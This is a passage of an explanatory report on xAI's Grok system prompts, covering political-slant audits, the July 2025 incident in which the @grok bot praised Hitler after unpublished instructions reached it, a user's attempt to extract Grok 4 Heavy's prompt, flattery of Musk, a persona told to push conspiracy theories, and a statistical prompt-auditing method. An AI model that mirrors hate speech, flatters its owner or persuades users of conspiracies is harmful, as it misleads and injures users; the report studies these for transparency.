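The website's score may have more than doubled because of a new prompt, or because xAI switched web users to another model. Later that month, Scarso and colleagues tested Grok 4 Fast, a quicker version, through the API, and it scored 70, almost the same as the website. Grok 4 still scored 24. They list a model switch among the possible causes. Their comparison shows that the web service changed while the API model did not, but it doesn't show what changed.

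*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested the more recent Grok 4.3 through the API in July 2026, so the results mostly reflect training and not the instructions on grok.com. Scripted users revealed their views on abortion in small talk, asked whether it should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. Grok declined to take a position in 85% of its replies. When it did take one, Timoneda scored it from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). These scores averaged 0.07 for strongly conservative users, in agreement with their views, and 4.05 for strongly liberal users, near the middle of the scale.

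Grok 3, tested with the same script in February 2026, had also avoided most of the questions, but it sided with whichever user it was talking to, and its answers to strong liberals reached 9.2. Timoneda points out that the comparison shows a change in behaviour but not its cause.

Grok 4.3's conservative tilt is still surprising, given that the Times found Grok without xAI's instructions about as neutral as its rivals. The results may be compatible, since the two tests used different questions and the Times's users had no declared politics. If they aren't, part of the slant that xAI used to add through the prompt now comes from training, and reading the files on GitHub wouldn't reveal it.

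## Did the published prompts match what Grok was running, and are they still updated?

For about 16 hours on 7 and 8 July 2025, the @grok bot ran with at least one instruction that xAI had never published, and during that time it praised Hitler. xAI then posted revised prompts and kept updating its public repository until November 2025. As of September 2026, it had added nothing more, although it had released several new Grok models.

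### The posts of 8 July

The worst posts followed a flood that killed children at a Christian summer camp in Texas. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that a troll account named Cindy Steinberg called the children "future fascists". The @grok bot replied that people with surnames like Steinberg "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism", adding "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler, then described camps after someone asked why.

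The bot also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein. It later claimed this was "pure satire", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

People who looked in the public repository for an explanation saw that xAI had added the "politically incorrect" line only two days earlier, which made it an obvious possible cause. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that a single sentence can "fundamentally change" how these systems respond. Willison also suspected the new lines.

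### xAI blames old code

On 12 July, xAI gave a different explanation in *Update on where has @grok been & what happened*. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, it had updated code that runs before the bot's model receives its instructions. The update accidentally added a block of "deprecated" instructions, which engineers had stopped using but hadn't deleted. xAI switched the bot off on X at about 3:13 PM the next day. It said the language model was not the cause and that no other Grok service was affected.

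xAI then ran ablations: it removed instructions and retested the bot to see whether the bad answers went away. It blamed three lines:

- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
- Grok should reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

According to xAI, these lines made the bot put an engaging reply ahead of its values and repeat any hate speech already in the thread. Musk had similarly called Grok "too compliant to user prompts" on 9 July.

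Mirroring is a good explanation for the answer about Hitler, because the question was leading. It is a less obvious one for the remarks about surnames. According to Czopek, the post that prompted them was cruel but didn't mention Jews, though other users in the thread may have.

### The missing line

Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the first of the three lines and didn't find it, which is a problem for both explanations.

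The commentators had been trying to explain the bot's behaviour from an incomplete copy of its instructions. The timing also supports xAI's explanation, since the posts came within hours of the code update, while the "politically incorrect" line had been public since 6 July. But the published line could still have contributed, because it was apparently in the bot's prompt along with the old instructions and encouraged similar behaviour. If the bot went wrong only when both were present, removing either would have fixed it, and testing only the old instructions would have made them look like the sole cause. xAI did not mention the published line in its account or say whether the ablations covered it.

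xAI's actions don't settle the matter either. It deleted the published line on 8 July, so somebody there probably suspected it, and it restored a version within days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes the revised wording, which required "empirical evidence" for politically incorrect claims, as the 13 July copy of the Grok 4 prompt does. xAI also told Grok to avoid engaging with users who try to manipulate or provoke it.

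Outsiders have to take most of xAI's explanation on trust, because they can't see when the missing line was in use, why xAI retired it or how it came back. The public history begins in May 2025, so xAI may have dropped the line before it had promised to publish anything. But a neighbouring instruction in the old block, the "extremely skeptical" passage, also appears in the @grok file that xAI published in May, so at least part of the block is probably not very old.

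Ian Bicking raised a more basic objection, which Willison added to his own post. Bicking thought it credulous to blame a system prompt at all, because a small edit doesn't turn other companies' models into Nazis. If xAI's prompt did unlock this behaviour, xAI had been careless about the safety of the underlying model. This seems right and is compatible with xAI's account, because the old instructions could have triggered the posts even if a better-trained model would have ignored them.

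### What else was missing?

xAI updated the repository by hand, and Willison called this process "clearly not adequate for the job". He wanted the repository to update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. That would help with forgotten or late updates, but it might not have caught the error of 7 July. The old instructions came from code that added text to the prompt, so an automatic copy of the usual prompt file could have missed them too. To catch that kind of error, xAI would have to record the complete text that reaches the model, with users' private messages removed.

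Willison's copy of the Grok 4 prompt also lacks the tool descriptions, which cover what the model's search tools do and how to use them. These descriptions could affect an answer on a political topic. Anthropic's published prompts lack them too.

xAI also gave Grok personas with their own prompts. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing these, including one for a persona that xAI had explicitly told to convince users of conspiracy theories. When the Future of Life Institute listed the repository's contents in late 2025, the list had no persona prompts.

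The accusation about Grok 4 Heavy is much weaker. On 12 July Willison shared an anonymous user's report that the AI researcher Jeremy Howard had passed on. The user had asked Heavy for its system prompt and, after 98 seconds, got the reply "Unable to show system prompt." The user then asked whether this was because of explicit instructions not to reveal it, and the reply was yes. Such instructions would have contradicted Babuschkin's statement that xAI doesn't protect its prompts.

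In a later correction, Willison said the refusal might be a display bug, because the prompt apparently contained XML tags (markup in angle brackets) that the website failed to show properly. Another user asked Heavy to replace the brackets with underscores and got a long text back. In a second correction, Willison said this text might not be Heavy's prompt, since Heavy could have searched the web and found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt.

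The text in the screenshot opens by calling Grok "a curious AI", but Willison's copy of the Grok 4 prompt opens with "You are Grok 4 built by xAI". So the screenshot text could be Heavy's own prompt, or an older Grok prompt from the web. Heavy's "yes" is weak evidence of a secrecy rule, because the user suggested the answer in the question.

### Was xAI still more open than its rivals?

John Gruber of the technology blog Daring Fireball pointed out that publishing prompt changes had been xAI's main argument for trusting it after the "white genocide" episode. "Turns out they don't publish all of them", he wrote. Gruber relied partly on the Heavy story, but the missing line alone supports his complaint.

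xAI does have a good defence. It printed the embarrassing instructions in its own account of 12 July, and Willison could find the gap only because of that. A company that kept all its prompts secret would never have faced the criticism. The repository also included the text that xAI puts in front of requests to its models through the API, which Anthropic's disclosure doesn't cover. Its licence allowed anyone to reuse the prompts.

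The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) compares nine companies and gives only Anthropic and xAI any credit for publishing system prompts. It rates the other seven, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as having "no transparency" about their prompts.

OpenAI publishes a rulebook of about 28,000 words on how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. The index found no such document from xAI. It gave xAI a D for information sharing, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-. Publishing the prompt has some value, but it doesn't make up for not disclosing what xAI trains its models to do.

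### The updates stop

In November 2025, the @grok bot began insisting that Musk was better than everyone at almost everything. It said he was fitter than LeBron James and funnier than Jerry Seinfeld. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reported that xAI had updated the repository three days earlier. The additions included a ban on "snarky one-liners" and an instruction not to base answers on the beliefs of Musk, xAI or past Grok posts.

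Nothing in the published text clearly explained the flattery. The private chatbot answered that James has the better physique, so the problem seemed confined to X. The bot on X might have had another unpublished instruction, or its training or the posts it was reading might have caused the flattery. Readers couldn't tell which from the public files.

That seems to have been the last update. xAI has since become part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX and is now called SpaceXAI. In September 2026, SpaceXAI's GitHub page listed the last change to the prompts as 18 November 2025. The *grok-prompts* page on SourcePulse, a service that tracks repositories, also dated the last commit to about November.

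The Future of Life Institute gives the date as December 2025. GitHub's date is more reliable, though the two differ by only a few weeks. The institute also wrote that xAI "regularly releases" its prompts, which was no longer true when the index appeared.

The gap covers at least two new models. Musk said that Grok 4.5 would become available to the public on 9 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026). Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, as Hall (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*. The repository hadn't changed since November, so it can't have contained a new prompt for either. SpaceXAI could have kept using the old text with the new models, but readers can't tell from the repository.

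Based on the release date in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026), Grok 4.7 came out at about the time of the GitHub snapshot. It is therefore unclear whether SpaceXAI published a prompt for that model or resumed updating its published prompts before December.

This may explain why Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. xAI's repository was still public, so the remark wasn't literally true, but it was a fair description of who was publishing current prompts.

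SpaceXAI still publishes some prompts. In July 2026 it released the source code of its coding agent, Grok Build, including the prompts, after researchers found that the tool was uploading users' entire code repositories to xAI's cloud storage. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) reports that the main prompt doesn't require secrecy, but that the prompts for its subagents, which handle parts of a task, forbid them to reveal their instructions to users. The rule is strange because anyone can read those instructions on GitHub. SpaceXAI updated Grok Build's code as recently as 10 September, so it was maintaining these public files while those for the chatbot and the @grok bot went out of date.

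### What can outsiders check for themselves?

Users can check a published prompt by asking the chatbot to repeat its prompt and comparing the two. A match is decent evidence that the chatbot is running the published prompt, though a model with web search could have found the text online. If the two differ, the chatbot could have repeated its prompt incorrectly.

A statistical test avoids this problem because it looks only at the chatbot's ordinary answers. Kröger and Barkett adapted one called Prompt Detective, which other researchers had designed to find out whether a service was using a particular system prompt. It works as follows:

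1. **Collect two batches of answers.** The auditor asks the same few questions many times, once as a baseline and again later. Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five open-ended questions for each experiment.
2. **Turn the answers into numbers.** Software converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor averages the vectors in each batch and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction and lower if they diverge.
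3. **Shuffle the answers.** For each question, the auditor mixes the answers from both batches, splits them at random into two new batches and calculates the similarity again. Many repetitions reveal how much the similarity varies by chance.
4. **Compare.** The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the similarity was as low as the real one, or lower. If it is below 0.05, the auditor concludes that the prompts differ.

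Suppose the real batches have a similarity of 0.93, and only 8 of 1,000 shuffles produce a value that low. The p-value is then 0.008, so the auditor has good reason to think something changed.

Kröger and Barkett tried this on short prompts that gave the model a religious outlook and on prompts that made it believe a conspiracy theory without saying so. They also tested the published Grok 4 prompt against their conservative Christian version of it.

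| Change to the prompt | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious outlook | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Hidden conspiracy belief | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Hidden conspiracy belief | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Hidden conspiracy belief | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
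| Conservative Christian rewrite | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The conspiracy theory results are the most impressive, because the questions were about politics in general and never mentioned the theory. The Grok result is less impressive, because Kröger and Barkett wrote only one altered version of the Grok 4 prompt, so all 37 successes detected the same large edit. They do not show that the test would catch a change to the media line alone.

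The method also can't show whether answers moved left or right, only that they changed. It assumes that the company hasn't replaced the model. An auditor who ran a test every week at a threshold of 0.05 would expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changed. An auditor who starts after the company has begun to steer the chatbot will record the steered answers as normal.

Prompt Detective could in principle test directly whether grok.com runs the published prompt. An auditor would send the published text to the same model through the API and compare its answers with the website's. Kröger and Barkett did not try this. It would be hard to do well because the API and the website may differ in their tools and hidden settings, so a clear difference in answers could have several causes. Finding no difference wouldn't prove that the prompts were identical.

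### What do the rules require?

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 7.1, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, a company that signs the code must write a report on its model that includes the system prompt. The report must also cover the principles the model should follow, how it should rank them, and the topics on which it should refuse instructions.

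xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but that is the chapter with this measure. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed, so they have agreed to show the regulator prompts that they don't show the public.

The report goes to the EU's AI Office, and Measure 7.1 does not require the company to publish the prompt. The report is also a poor way to catch sudden changes. xAI added the 7 July instructions by accident and removed them within days, so they would probably never have appeared in a report.

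In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Under the order, vendors should be able to meet this transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents.

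This matters because Grok had been rolled out across the US government, as The Verge noted in November 2025. Under the order, xAI could give an agency its evaluations and withhold the prompt. Even if xAI chose to disclose the prompt, it could do so only to the agency, without updating the public repository.
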